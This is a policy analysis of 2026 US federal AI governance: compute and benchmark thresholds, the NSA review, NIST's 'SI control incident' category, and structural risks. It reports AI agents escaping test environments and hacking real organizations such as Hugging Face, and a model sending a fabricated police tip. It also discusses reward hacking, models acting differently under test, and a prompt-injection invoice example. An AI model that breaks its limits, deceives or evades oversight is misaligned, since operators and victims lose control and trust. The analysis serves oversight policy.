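The White House also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners before its public launch. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepted the case for extensive testing but objected to "the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

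### The two presidential orders compared

| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^26 training operations for reporting; dangerous abilities for the definition | A score on cyber benchmarks |
| Hazards named | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Cyberattacks |
| Who decides | No official for the definition; companies counted their own operations | The NSA's director |
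| Public or secret | Public definition and threshold; confidential answers | Classified benchmarks; unpublished framework |
| Voluntary or binding | Companies had to report | Developers volunteer |
| What the government gets | Information about training, security and tests | Up to 30 days with the model itself |

The 2023 order covered more hazards than the 2026 order, which provides for closer examination of fewer models. Testing a model gives better evidence than a company's answers to a questionnaire, but under the 2026 order the government can count on access to a model only if the developer agrees.

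Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The model can guide a beginner through much of the work of making a dangerous virus, but it is no better at hacking than models already on sale.

Under Executive Order 14110, the computation used to train the model would have been enough to require the company to report. The model would also have met the definition of a dual-use foundation model in section 3(k), since it substantially lowers the barrier to biological weapons for non-experts. The company would have had to share the results of any red-team tests it had run on biological weapons. The government could not have blocked the release, but it would have known which company to contact about the model.

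Under Executive Order 14409, the model would fall below the NSA's threshold. If the company asked, it would learn that the model isn't covered and could release it the next day. The testing center might examine the model under a separate voluntary agreement, if the company has one. If the company signed the September accord, it also promised to monitor its models for biosecurity risks, but its own staff and auditor would do the checking.

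A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could be better at hacking than any other model but weak in biology. Such a model would have fallen below the 2023 reporting threshold, even though it met the definition of a dangerous model. The 2026 benchmarks should identify it if its developer submits it.

### Objections and replies

Critics object first to the framework's secrecy. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from the left and right wants the White House to publish it. The large companies that have read the framework can plan their training and release dates around it, while smaller ones have to guess. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues more broadly that the public should not have to accept AI on "institutional faith".

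There is a good reason to classify the tests themselves, since a developer could train a model on public questions, or train it to fail them and so avoid review. But that is no reason to classify the rule that determines which models are reviewed. De Mooy points out that export controls on encryption long had public thresholds, such as key length in bits, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. Officials could similarly announce that they will review any model able to break into a defended company network without human help, and keep the test network secret. The need to protect the tests is also no reason to hide how the government chooses trusted partners.

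The restriction to cyber is easier to defend as a starting point, because AI models have already broken into real companies' systems, but it makes little sense as a permanent limit. If the government waited for a biological attack to demonstrate the danger, it would have evidence only after people had been killed or injured. President Trump could assign classified testing for biological weapons risks to other agencies, as the 2024 plan did, without burdening the NSA.

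Discretion is a more serious problem because developers have no stated way to challenge a decision. De Mooy accepts that reviewing frontier models before release is reasonable, but wants written reasons, an appeal to another authority, and automatic permission to release when the review period ends. She also notes that roughly 100 organizations had been approved for access without published selection criteria.

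Such rules would help the government too, as the June shutdown shows. Anthropic had disagreed with the Pentagon months earlier over surveillance and autonomous weapons. No public evidence shows that the dispute influenced the Commerce Department's letter, but without published criteria, the department can't easily prove that it didn't.

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the scheme "voluntary in form", and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation, told Nolan that it was a "de facto licensing regime". The best evidence for this view is Kessler's testimony. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's pathway.

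Section 3(c) limits how officials may read the order's own provisions on frontier models, but it doesn't limit Commerce's export powers. Developers that cooperate with the government can still be subject to those powers. Anthropic says it worked with the government for weeks before Fable 5's launch to test the model's safeguards, much as the order now invites developers to do.

A voluntary scheme can start quickly. Agencies finished the 2026 framework in two months, whereas Commerce took almost a year to propose a binding reporting rule under Executive Order 14110 and never finalized it. Speed matters because models' hacking ability improves within months. But under a voluntary scheme, developers have no legal right to a fair process, and the public has no assurance that a reluctant company will take part. Anthropic said after the shutdown that it supports a statute that would let the government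 block unsafe models through clear and transparent procedures. Only Congress can pass such a statute, and it would also have to decide whether to give the power to the NSA or, as Representative Lori Trahan argues, to a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

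## Where federal documents place loss of control

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Federal documents have handled this risk less consistently than the risks of weapons or cyberattacks. The review under Executive Order 14409 mainly gives defenders a head start on criminals, and it does little when a model breaks into a computer that nobody told it to attack.

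*Defense in Depth* (March 2024) gave the clearest early account of loss of control. The State Department commissioned the report in late 2022 from Gladstone AI, a small company that briefs officials on AI. It named two catastrophic risks, weaponization and loss of control. Weaponization meant using AI to design or carry out biological, chemical or cyber attacks. Loss of control meant that advanced systems might escape their developers' control and act against people's interests, because nobody knew how to give a very capable system exactly the goals its developers intended.

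Gladstone recommended a new federal agency whose permission companies would need to train the largest models. The report is not government policy and carries a notice that it does not reflect the views of the State Department or the government. Neither administration adopted its two risk categories.

Pairing weaponization with loss of control is still useful because the two risks call for different work. A government can counter weaponization by finding people with bad intentions and deterring or arresting them, but loss of control may not involve anyone with bad intentions. Few AI agents in 2024 could do much unsupervised, so Gladstone relied heavily on interviews with more than 200 people, including staff at leading AI companies. The agents' limited abilities also made loss of control easy to put off, and a few months later NTIA called control evasion "as-yet speculative".

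### Partial mentions before October 2026

Other federal texts covered parts of the problem. Executive Order 14110 gave evasion of human control as an example of a dangerous ability. NIST's draft Generative AI Profile listed misaligned goals, but NIST later cut them. President Biden's 2024 memorandum called for tests of autonomous malicious behavior, and the 2025 Action Plan recommended research on control. These texts dealt with what a model could do or what scientists should study, and officials had no federal label for an actual escape by a model.

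A September 2025 bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal defines a "loss-of-control scenario". *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, lists the conditions. A system qualifies if, for example, it acts contrary to human instructions, goes beyond its intended scope, alters safety constraints without permission, pursues goals its designers did not intend, or subverts oversight or shutdown.

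Some of these conditions are easy to meet. For example, a chatbot that writes 300 words when its user asked for 200 has acted contrary to instructions. The bill's list ends with unpredictable behavior that is harmful to humanity. If the harm requirement applies only to that last item, the definition covers many ordinary errors.

In spring 2026 the NSA, CISA and agencies from several allied countries published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. According to ExecutiveGov, one of its five classes of risk is "behavior risks", so an official list now included an agent's own conduct alongside problems such as excessive privileges and bad configuration. But the NSA addressed the guidance to organizations that use agents, including those in the defense sector, and the escapes of that summer began inside the companies that build agents.

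### The SI control incident

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed that their models had escaped test environments and hacked real organizations, as CyberScoop reported. On 16 October 2026 NIST, the NSA and CISA responded with a category for such events, the "SI control incident". They wrote that traditional cybersecurity principles still mattered but that the incidents raised new considerations, mainly because the newest systems act as agents and are good at hacking.

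Under the full definition given in National Law Review, the agent's significant, uninstructed action must compromise a policy, control or security measure that the operator imposed to define the agent's task or ensure human oversight.

The operator's limits can be "explicit or implicit". A company that asks an agent to tidy up its software doesn't usually think to forbid it from reading the payroll, but any employee would know not to. The agencies needed to include implicit limits because nobody can list everything an agent shouldn't do. But people will argue afterwards about what the implicit limits were, and an operator that gave careless instructions can claim that the agent broke one.

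Under this definition, an agent can cause a control incident without having a hidden goal, deceiving anyone or doing any damage. That makes the category workable, since investigators can often establish from logs what an agent did, while nobody can yet read a model's goals reliably. It also mixes accidents with misalignment, because the category covers both an agent that misreads its permissions and one that deliberately gets around them. Clearer permissions might fix the misreading but would do little about the deliberate evasion.

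The agencies also defined a "near-miss" as an event that did not become an incident but posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Besides hacking, their examples of control incidents include an agent moving physical equipment in unauthorized ways, contacting outsiders, exploiting a weakness created by human error, or making unauthorized payments.

The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA as saying that the guidance is particularly for agents with "reduced safeguards" that companies have not yet deployed. So the category applies before release.

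### Why an agent that an attacker misleads does not count

An action is "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. The agencies treat actions that result from prompt injection or a planted backdoor as instructed. Suppose a thief hides an instruction in an invoice, and a company's bill-paying agent follows it and sends $50,000 to a new account. The agent has broken its limits and done something the company never wanted, but the event is not an SI control incident.

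Now suppose there is no thief. The company measures the agent by how fast it clears invoices, and the agent raises its own payment limit to pay a $50,000 bill without waiting for a manager. That would be a control incident because the agent departed from its task on its own.

The distinction makes sense because the two failures need different fixes. After the theft, the company has to look for an attacker and stop the agent from obeying text in invoices. The early payment involved no attacker, so the company has to fix the agent, its training or the way the company measures it.

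Existing cybersecurity guidance already covers the theft. It deals with computer systems as targets, while the new category deals with the AI system as the source of the problem. Both can apply to one event. If an agent breaks into another firm's network on its own, its operator has had a control incident and the other firm a cybersecurity incident.

*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga, calls the exclusion of prompt injection a blind spot for companies that agents might harm. It argues that people who lose money don't care whether a thief or a badly trained agent took it. That is fair, but an attack through an agent still counts as a cybersecurity incident.

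Finding out which kind of event has occurred may be harder. Participants in a NIST workshop in May 2026 warned that ordinary monitoring may miss prompt injection and unauthorized actions by agents. They also said, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, that an AI system may behave differently when investigators try to reproduce an incident. An operator that finds no hidden instruction therefore hasn't proved there was none. Developers also have a reason to prefer an explanation that blames an outsider.

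The operator's own instructions can cause as much confusion. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three in which its Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems, according to The Space Lab's *Trump's White House Is Testing OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google* (2026). The TechRadar piece adds that the models had been told they were in an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test machines online.

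Anthropic had asked the models to hack, and they hacked what they could reach, but attacking strangers was outside the intended task. The agencies' example about weaknesses that human error creates suggests that they would count such cases as loss of control, even if the models followed instructions and people made the mistake. Counting them seems better, because excluding every misconfigured test would remove many of the events that prompted the category.

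### NIST's plan to separate attacks from malfunctions

NIST is also working out how its general incident guidance should deal with AI. At the May workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed two categories in *AI Incident Management*. In the first, AI is "the object" because someone compromises the security of an AI system, for example by stealing a model or tampering with its training data. In the second, AI is "the subject" because the use or failure of an AI system causes harm while its security is intact.

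The category with AI as the subject has two branches, misuse and malfunction. Misuse includes a criminal getting a model's help with a bioweapon. Malfunction includes hallucinations, flattery that feeds a user's delusions, and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in ways its designers didn't want. Reward hacking is the entry closest to misalignment. Calling it a malfunction is reasonable for a response team that has to deal with the harm, but the label may lead the team to expect a passive fault, when a capable model might keep looking for new ways around each correction.

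In another workshop presentation, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, Nelson (2026) describes AI in the role of "deceiver", for instance when an attacker uses it to write better phishing messages. The AI in that example is neither the victim nor malfunctioning, and the case would count as misuse under the other two speakers' scheme.

| Event | NIST's proposed category | SI control incident? |
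|---|---|---|
| A thief hides an instruction in an invoice and an agent obeys it | AI under attack | No |
| A chatbot helps a criminal plan a biological attack | Misuse | No, because a person asked |
| A chatbot invents a drug allergy in a patient's summary | Malfunction | No, because it broke no limit on its task |
| An agent breaks out of a test environment to raise its score | Malfunction | Yes, if the action is significant |

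NIST published the workshop's findings in Internal Report 8621 on 2 November 2026. It plans to update Special Publication 800-61, its main guidance on responding to cybersecurity incidents. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) had revised that guidance only 19 months earlier. According to MeriTalk, attacks on AI would go into Part A and the other harms into a possible Part B. NIST has set no deadlines.

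Part B would cover both a terrorist's use of a chatbot and an agent's escape, although the two have little in common except that neither involves breaking into the AI system. NIST's road map also includes separate voluntary principles for highly capable agents that leave their task during training and testing, which matches the October guidance. Agents that go wrong after release are less well covered. The October practices may apply to companies that deploy agents, but they are mainly for developers and testers, and NIST hasn't committed to writing Part B.

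### The White House Accord and its deadlines

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of checks for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
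2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running all of these checks.

Under the accord, the companies should also make sure that their models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. This concerns a model's own conduct, which Executive Order 14409 does not address. The accord currently creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding and the signatories accepted that turning its measures into law might eventually make sense.

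CNA (2026), citing a White House statement, reports that members of the Super Intelligence Force met the companies on 3 December to set dates. The force's 120-day report is due about 1 February 2027.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls that "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas" |
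| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting that reviews compliance |

The White House said the purpose of monitoring alignment was to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This is much closer to what safety researchers mean by "alignment" than NIST's use of the word in March to describe a Chinese model's agreement with Communist Party positions. But it covers only part of the problem, because a model could mislead its developers about the results of a safety test while staying within its permitted systems, and access controls would not detect this.

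The Force's report is also due just a day after the companies' standards, so the Force can describe the standards but can hardly judge whether they work. The accord's outside check is an auditor that each company hires.

### The Hugging Face attack under each scheme

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability in a restricted environment when they escaped and reached the open internet. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face while trying to complete the test, according to The Space Lab's report on OpenAI's disclosure.

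Several of the schemes below had ended or did not yet exist at the time of the event. The table includes them to compare how each scheme would classify it.

| Scheme | Where the attack falls | What the label would bring |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's Framework (2023) | Harm to an organization, through a security breach | Advice |
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | No category for events; the model's hacking ability may meet the definition | A duty to report certain test results |
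| DHS's infrastructure categories (2024) | Looks like an attack using AI to Hugging Face; a design failure at OpenAI | Advice |
| NIST's Generative AI Profile (2024) | Information security | Suggested actions |
| OMB's M-25-21 (2025) | Outside the scheme, as this was not an agency's use of AI | Nothing |
| The testing center's evaluations | Cyber, which the center measures by directing a model to attack | A score |
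| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | No category for events; the model may be a covered frontier model | An optional review before release |
| The White House Accord (September 2026) | Conduct that the companies promised to prevent | No legal penalty |
| SI control incident (October 2026) | Fits the definition | Voluntary reports to NIST and the NSA |
| NIST's proposed incident categories | AI as the subject, and probably as the object too | Nothing yet |

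Executive Order 14110 would probably have applied more clearly to the tests than to the escape. OpenAI would have had to report the results of red-team tests for hacking, but the order did not specify whether an unplanned break-in during a test counted as a result. The order's example of evading human control through deception or obfuscation doesn't clearly cover the escape either, because an agent can get out through a software flaw without misleading anyone.

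Under Executive Order 14409, the attack would not change the model's status, which depends only on its benchmark score. The White House finished the testing framework weeks after the breaches (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). Even if the framework had been ready earlier, it would have offered review only before a planned release, and these agents were still in testing.

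DHS's categories might not apply if officials did not regard Hugging Face as critical infrastructure, though information technology is one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors.

NIST's proposed categories are hard to apply when an AI system attacks an AI supplier. Raunak and Cihon put compromised suppliers of models and datasets under attacks on AI, and Hugging Face is such a supplier. The agents that broke in were AI as the subject, and the models stored on the site could have been AI as the object. An analyst could reasonably count this incident in Part A, in Part B or in both. NIST could prevent that by recording the source and the target separately, which would also show how often AI systems attack other AI systems.

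The attack best fits the category of SI control incident, since OpenAI did not direct its agents to attack Hugging Face and no adversary is known to have directed them to. The label has little effect, because a company that voluntarily reports such an event to NIST and the NSA takes on no new duties under the guidance. Ordinary laws on computer security incidents still apply.

### Can an incident category cover a catastrophe that happens once?

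In incident response, an organization deals with an event, works out what went wrong, tells others and does better the next time. Because this approach depends on there being a next time, it suits an agent that breaks into a website but not one that nobody ever manages to stop.

The October category covers more or less of the risk depending on how "loss of control" is defined. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. IST's definition is stricter, requiring that the AI system diverge so far from its authorized limits that its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the unwanted results.

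If an agent escapes and engineers shut it down the next day, the escape is an SI control incident. It could also be loss of control under RAND's definition if the consequences might have been catastrophic. It isn't loss of control under IST's definition, because the engineers could still stop the agent. The federal category therefore mostly describes events that come before loss of control as IST defines it.

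This is useful if warning signs come before a catastrophe. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect them to, because they think loss of control is more likely to emerge gradually than all at once. They propose a scale from 0 to 5. At level 1, researchers have seen warning signs only in laboratories or controlled tests. Signs of level 4 include widespread incidents in real use, evidence of strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work.

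The events of summer 2026 don't fit the scale well. They began in controlled tests, which suggests level 1, but they affected real organizations, which suggests a much higher level. The scale, published in February, is based on the assumption that the effects of a test stay within the test environment.

The claim that onset is gradual is also a judgment, since nobody has seen the process run to the end. Somani and colleagues warn that models may behave differently in tests than in ordinary use, so a capable model could give few signs at the lower levels. Signs also help only if people notice them. The TechRadar piece reports that an Anthropic model sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police in July and that nobody caught it for 72 days. A report that late can still teach other companies something, but it would not help stop a model that was copying itself between servers.

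A record of small incidents also does not put a reassuring limit on the chance of a large one. By a statistical rule of thumb, if an event has not happened in N independent trials, one can be about 95 percent confident that its chance is below 3/N per trial. For Anthropic's 141,000 test runs, that limit is about 1 in 47,000, the same as the rate of break-ins, which occurred in three runs. These figures alone therefore cannot show that a catastrophe is less likely than a break-in. There are good reasons to think it is far less likely, but they come from what current models can do, not from the count.

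The guidance could make its warnings more useful by grading them, as *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Apollo Research, 2025) does. The playbook's lowest grade, "deviation", covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but fall below the economic threshold that DHS and other agencies use for national-level events. The word "significant" in the October definition separates incidents from trivial lapses. A higher threshold could mark the point at which the government takes over from the company. In 2025, RAND found no clear threshold for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response, and a voluntary definition doesn't supply one.

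Gruetzemacher (2026) argues that very little work addresses what to do once a system is operating outside human control. He proposes preparing a response and making infrastructure and institutions more resilient. Resilience matters most for an event that happens once, since hospitals and power companies have to be ready before it starts. The October guidance is for the companies whose agents might escape, so it doesn't cover that preparation.

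Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's distinction between active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines human control, and passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. The passive form would produce no incidents. A bank might let agents approve small loans, then large ones, and then set its lending policy, with the board agreeing to every step. The agents would have done nothing uninstructed, and the bank would have nothing to report, even if its staff could no longer run it without them.

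## Risks the federal lists leave out or reassign

Structural risks are hard to list because they produce no incident to report. Examples include a bank's gradual handover to AI agents, a few companies coming to control most computing power, and rival developers cutting their safety tests to beat each other to market. These can happen without an agent escaping or a criminal misusing a model. Federal documents mention such risks mostly in preambles, strategies and labor reports, which rarely create a duty to address them or a test for them.

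### What a count of 684 documents found

Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, measured how often federal documents discuss each kind of risk. They used 684 documents from January 2020 to 20 January 2026, including both proposals and enacted laws. The documents came from AGORA, the archive of AI laws and policies at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

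Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, compared each document with a list of 24 risks from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group. A document scored 1 for a risk it didn't mention, 2 for one it mentioned briefly, and 3 for one it addressed with clear measures, usually in a paragraph or more. The table shows the risks on that list closest to the four structural risks, with some others for comparison.

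| Risk on MIT's list | Documents that mention it | Documents with clear measures |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Competitive dynamics (racing) | 251 | 41 |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 64 | 16 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |
| Concentration of power | 21 | 1 |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 0 |
| Multi-agent risks (harm from AI agents interacting) | 9 | 1 |
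| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0 |

These counts are rough. The researchers chose the language model that produced them after comparing five models with six human reviewers on only six documents, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the model tends to find coverage wherever a text uses governance language, so the small numbers are more likely to be too high than too low. In its *AI Governance Map*, the Initiative also tells readers to disregard the result for "governance failure", which ranks second in the 684 documents, because the model didn't interpret the term well enough.

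The study gives a narrow bill the same weight as a major executive order. AGORA also leaves out most of the general laws that don't mention AI but can still apply to it, such as antitrust laws.

A wider count gives a similar result. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* included more than 1,000 documents, some of them foreign, as of 23 March 2026. The risks these documents cover least are AI welfare, multi-agent risks, the devaluation of human effort, concentration of power and environmental harm.

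ETO's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* examined 147 AI provisions that Congress passed between January 2020 and March 2025, most of them in annual defense bills. These provisions most often addressed risks to security, reliability and safety. Congress mostly ordered studies, funded research or brought people together, and seldom placed requirements on AI systems. At least one provision called for a study of how smart manufacturing affects factory jobs.

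### Concentration of power

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 covers market concentration more fully than any other federal document (AGORA, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, 2023). In the preamble, he warned that irresponsible use of AI could "stifle competition". In section 5.3, he told every agency writing AI policies to use its existing powers to promote competition, including by "addressing risks arising from concentrated control of key inputs".

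That duty had no deadline or measure, so nobody could easily show that an agency had failed to meet it. Biden only "encouraged" the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, to consider acting, because the order's definition of an agency excluded independent regulators. The Commerce Department had more specific instructions, such as opening the National Semiconductor Technology Center to startups. These duties ended with the order.

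The order focused on market power. A company could also gain political power by running the systems that courts, police forces and tax offices depend on, even if it had competitors and charged fair prices. None of the main federal schemes has a category for this risk.

Congress has worried about market power for longer than about catastrophic risk. IDDP (2023), a George Washington University review of AI bills, found that bills in the 2021–22 Congress mostly dealt with harms such as market power, discrimination and loss of privacy. According to The Policy Circle's *What Congress Is Doing on AI and Why It Matters*, committees have since been considering whether antitrust law can handle large AI systems.

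Power can also become concentrated within the government. The NSA's director, for example, helps set the standard for covered frontier models and applies it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that no outsider has the expertise and access to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards independently.

### Competition with China as a reason to go faster

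MIT's category of competitive dynamics covers companies or states that rush AI into use to gain an advantage, which makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. Suppose two companies each plan three months of safety tests. One cuts its tests to a month to reach customers first, and the other does the same to keep up. Both might have preferred the longer tests, but neither wanted to release later than the other.

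The coding marks this risk in 251 documents, far more than any other structural risk. The number is probably too high, since a model that reads too much into governance language could easily count a text that mentions the AI race only as something to win. Only 41 of the documents describe clear measures.

Winning the AI race is the main theme of recent executive branch documents. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), the Council of Economic Advisers credits the administration with laying the groundwork for American dominance through faster innovation, more infrastructure and deregulation, and quotes President Trump's promise that America will win the race. Even the Department of Labor's *AI Workforce Hub*, a page about AI's effect on workers, opens with how America will lead the AI race.

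The argument for speed is serious. The Council compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, when the countries that industrialized pulled away from the rest. The estimates it collects of how much AI could raise GDP range from about 1 percent to more than 45 percent. If the high estimates are right, a country that falls behind could become weaker and much poorer than its rivals.

But the more a lead is worth, the more dangerous the race becomes, because developers are more tempted to skip a test that might delay a model by three months. Federal strategies seldom treat competition with China as a source of risk as well as a reason to move quickly. One partial exception was a principle in Executive Order 14110, under which the government would promote AI safety with other nations, "including our competitors".

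Racing is also awkward to list with concentration because the remedies can conflict. Breaking up a dominant AI company could leave several smaller ones racing each other, while letting one company get far ahead would ease the pressure on it to cut corners but give it more power. An agency told to reduce both risks would need guidance on which matters more.

### Job loss as labor policy

Worker displacement gets more federal attention than concentration of power, but as a subject for labor agencies to study. In the preamble to Executive Order 14110, Biden warned that AI could "displace and disempower workers". Section 6 gave the government 180 days for three main tasks:

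- The Council of Economic Advisers had to report on AI's effects on the labor market.
- The Labor Department had to assess whether programs such as unemployment insurance could support workers displaced by AI, and suggest new laws if necessary.
- The Labor Department also had to publish best practices for employers, covering job displacement among other things.

Other agencies then had to consider encouraging employers to follow the best practices. Developers did not have to estimate how many jobs their models might replace.

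The Trump administration has kept AI's effects on the labor market with the Labor Department. GovAI's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* quotes the AI Action Plan's instruction to create a research hub that would lead "a sustained Federal effort to evaluate the impact of AI on the labor market". The hub is meant to combine public and private data on demand for jobs and skills and on AI's effect on productivity.

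In late April 2026, nine months after the Plan, an official said the Labor Department's AI workforce hub would open to the public in "the coming months", according to FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (2026). In June, CDO Magazine's *Labor Department to Launch AI Workforce Hub With New Economic Data Insights* (2026) reported that the department was still preparing the hub, which would include data from companies that had never shared such figures with the government.

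The department has also advised employers on training. Its February framework for AI literacy sets no new rules, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Agency Pushes Employers to Better Train Workers on AI Use* (2026). Keith Sonderling, a senior Labor Department official, expects AI to change jobs without replacing them. "You'll work side by side with AI," he said in GovCIO's *Labor Department's New Hub Aims to Prepare Workforce for AI*. Training is a sensible response if he is right, but it would help workers much less if AI could soon do the jobs they were training for.

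The Council of Economic Advisers' January 2026 report discusses AI's effects on the labor force but largely leaves out the case in which mass job loss is most likely, that of AI able to perform all human tasks. It covers only "narrow" or "specialized" AI, which can't do everything a person can. The Council says that AI able to perform all human tasks would lead to "a very different world" and deserves further study, but that the subject is generally outside the report's scope. The Council also notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Google all aim to build such AI or something beyond it.

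Two Senate bills would go further, at least on collecting data. According to AGORA's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* (2025), that bill would improve federal forecasts and require employers to disclose AI-related layoffs. It had not become law when AGORA copied the text in February 2026. The American Action Forum, a think tank, says another bill, S. 4476, would let companies choose whether to report workforce data and would give the Labor Department no direct funding for the work.

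### Gradual loss of influence over institutions

People could also gradually lose influence over governments and companies as those institutions hand more of their work to AI. The closest item on MIT's list is the loss of human agency, which 64 of the 684 documents mention. MIT defines it mainly as people delegating key decisions or feeling disempowered, so some of those documents probably aren't about institutions.

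Several federal texts address parts of the problem. NIST's Framework lists lost democratic participation as a harm to society. OMB's memorandum M-25-21 requires human oversight of high-impact AI, but agencies apply this requirement to one use at a time.

A benefits agency might first let AI summarize claims, then recommend decisions, and later train new staff. If a person signs off on every decision, each use could meet OMB's requirements. After ten years, perhaps nobody at the agency could judge a difficult claim without AI. Its managers would find it hard to reject the system's advice, and harder to replace the system. M-25-21 doesn't direct agencies to check for this dependence.

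CISA's 2025 guidance on industrial equipment comes closer because it lists overreliance on AI as a risk. The benefits agency could have staff decide a sample of claims without AI every year and record how long they took and how many they got wrong, just as a power company can test whether its staff could run the plant by hand.

### The case for short lists

NIST limited its Generative AI Profile to risks with an existing evidence base, and the evidence on jobs is disputed. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* calls the evidence on AI's current effects inconclusive, and GovAI reports that experts disagree widely about future effects. Some economists expect modest near-term effects, while several AI developers and other economists warn of large ones within one to five years.

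Structural risks are also hard to measure. Testers can't tell from a model how many people employers will dismiss, because that depends on the employers. A task force of the think tank SCSP (2026) concluded that the data needed to track such effects as they happen do not yet exist at the necessary scale or quality.

NIST doesn't have the authority to break up a company or pay unemployment benefits, but other bodies do, under laws that aren't specific to AI. ARI (2025), a workforce report, argues that existing education and retraining programs will be critical as AI changes the labor market. Hung and colleagues make a similar point about finance, which gets little attention in AI documents but is heavily regulated.

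Vague duties are risky because an official told to prevent "excessive concentration of power" could use that phrase against almost any large AI company, including one that had displeased the President. The June 2026 controls on Anthropic showed how hard it is for a developer to contest a risk that the government hasn't defined. Fairness and the distribution of wealth are also political questions, and a technical agency has no special standing to settle them.

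### What a missing category costs

Critics can argue that officials tend to fund, test and report on risks that already have a category. The federal testing center has a list of hazards and publishes scores for hacking, but nobody has given it, or any similar body, a list of structural risks to track. Being named in an order doesn't guarantee funding, though, since the Treasury made no specific budget request for its clearinghouse for software flaws.

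The argument from evidence can also become circular. The government doesn't require companies to report on AI and jobs, partly because the evidence is weak, and the lack of required reporting is part of why it stays weak. Waiting for better evidence adds to the delay before any law takes effect. Hung and colleagues found that several enacted AI provisions took more than a year to go from proposal to law, including one that took 664 days.

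Experts are more worried than the documents suggest. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about the same 24 risks. According to TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk*, the experts gave 18 of them more than a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic outcomes on current trends. Ten of the 24 risks appear in fewer than a tenth of the federal documents, so at least four of those ten must be among the 18. These estimates are opinions, and people who study AI risk may be more worried than most, but the results are a reason to collect better data.

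Voluntary commitments are unlikely to cover the risks that the federal lists leave out. Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, scored 21 governance instruments from 0 to 3 on each of 29 kinds of risk and found economic and societal risks almost entirely unaddressed. The scores are one person's judgments. Franklin attributes the result to companies writing rules where safety also serves their business, and says that none will write binding rules about its own market concentration. This explanation is relevant to the White House Accord of September 2026, under which companies promise to monitor their own models.

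Incomplete lists of AI risks also exist outside government. According to ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*, MIT researchers found that existing AI risk frameworks covered, on average, 34 percent of the 23 items then on the researchers' own list.

As with compute thresholds, how long a list should be depends on what its labels trigger. If a label lets an official stop a model's release, the list should be short and precise, and it should leave out "job loss". If a label only requires someone to count cases, there is much less reason to leave job loss out. Large employers could report each year how many positions they cut because AI now did the work. The figures would be imperfect, since a company might blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway or hide cuts that AI caused. Voluntary reporting, as in S. 4476, adds another problem, because the companies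 with the most embarrassing numbers have the least reason to take part.
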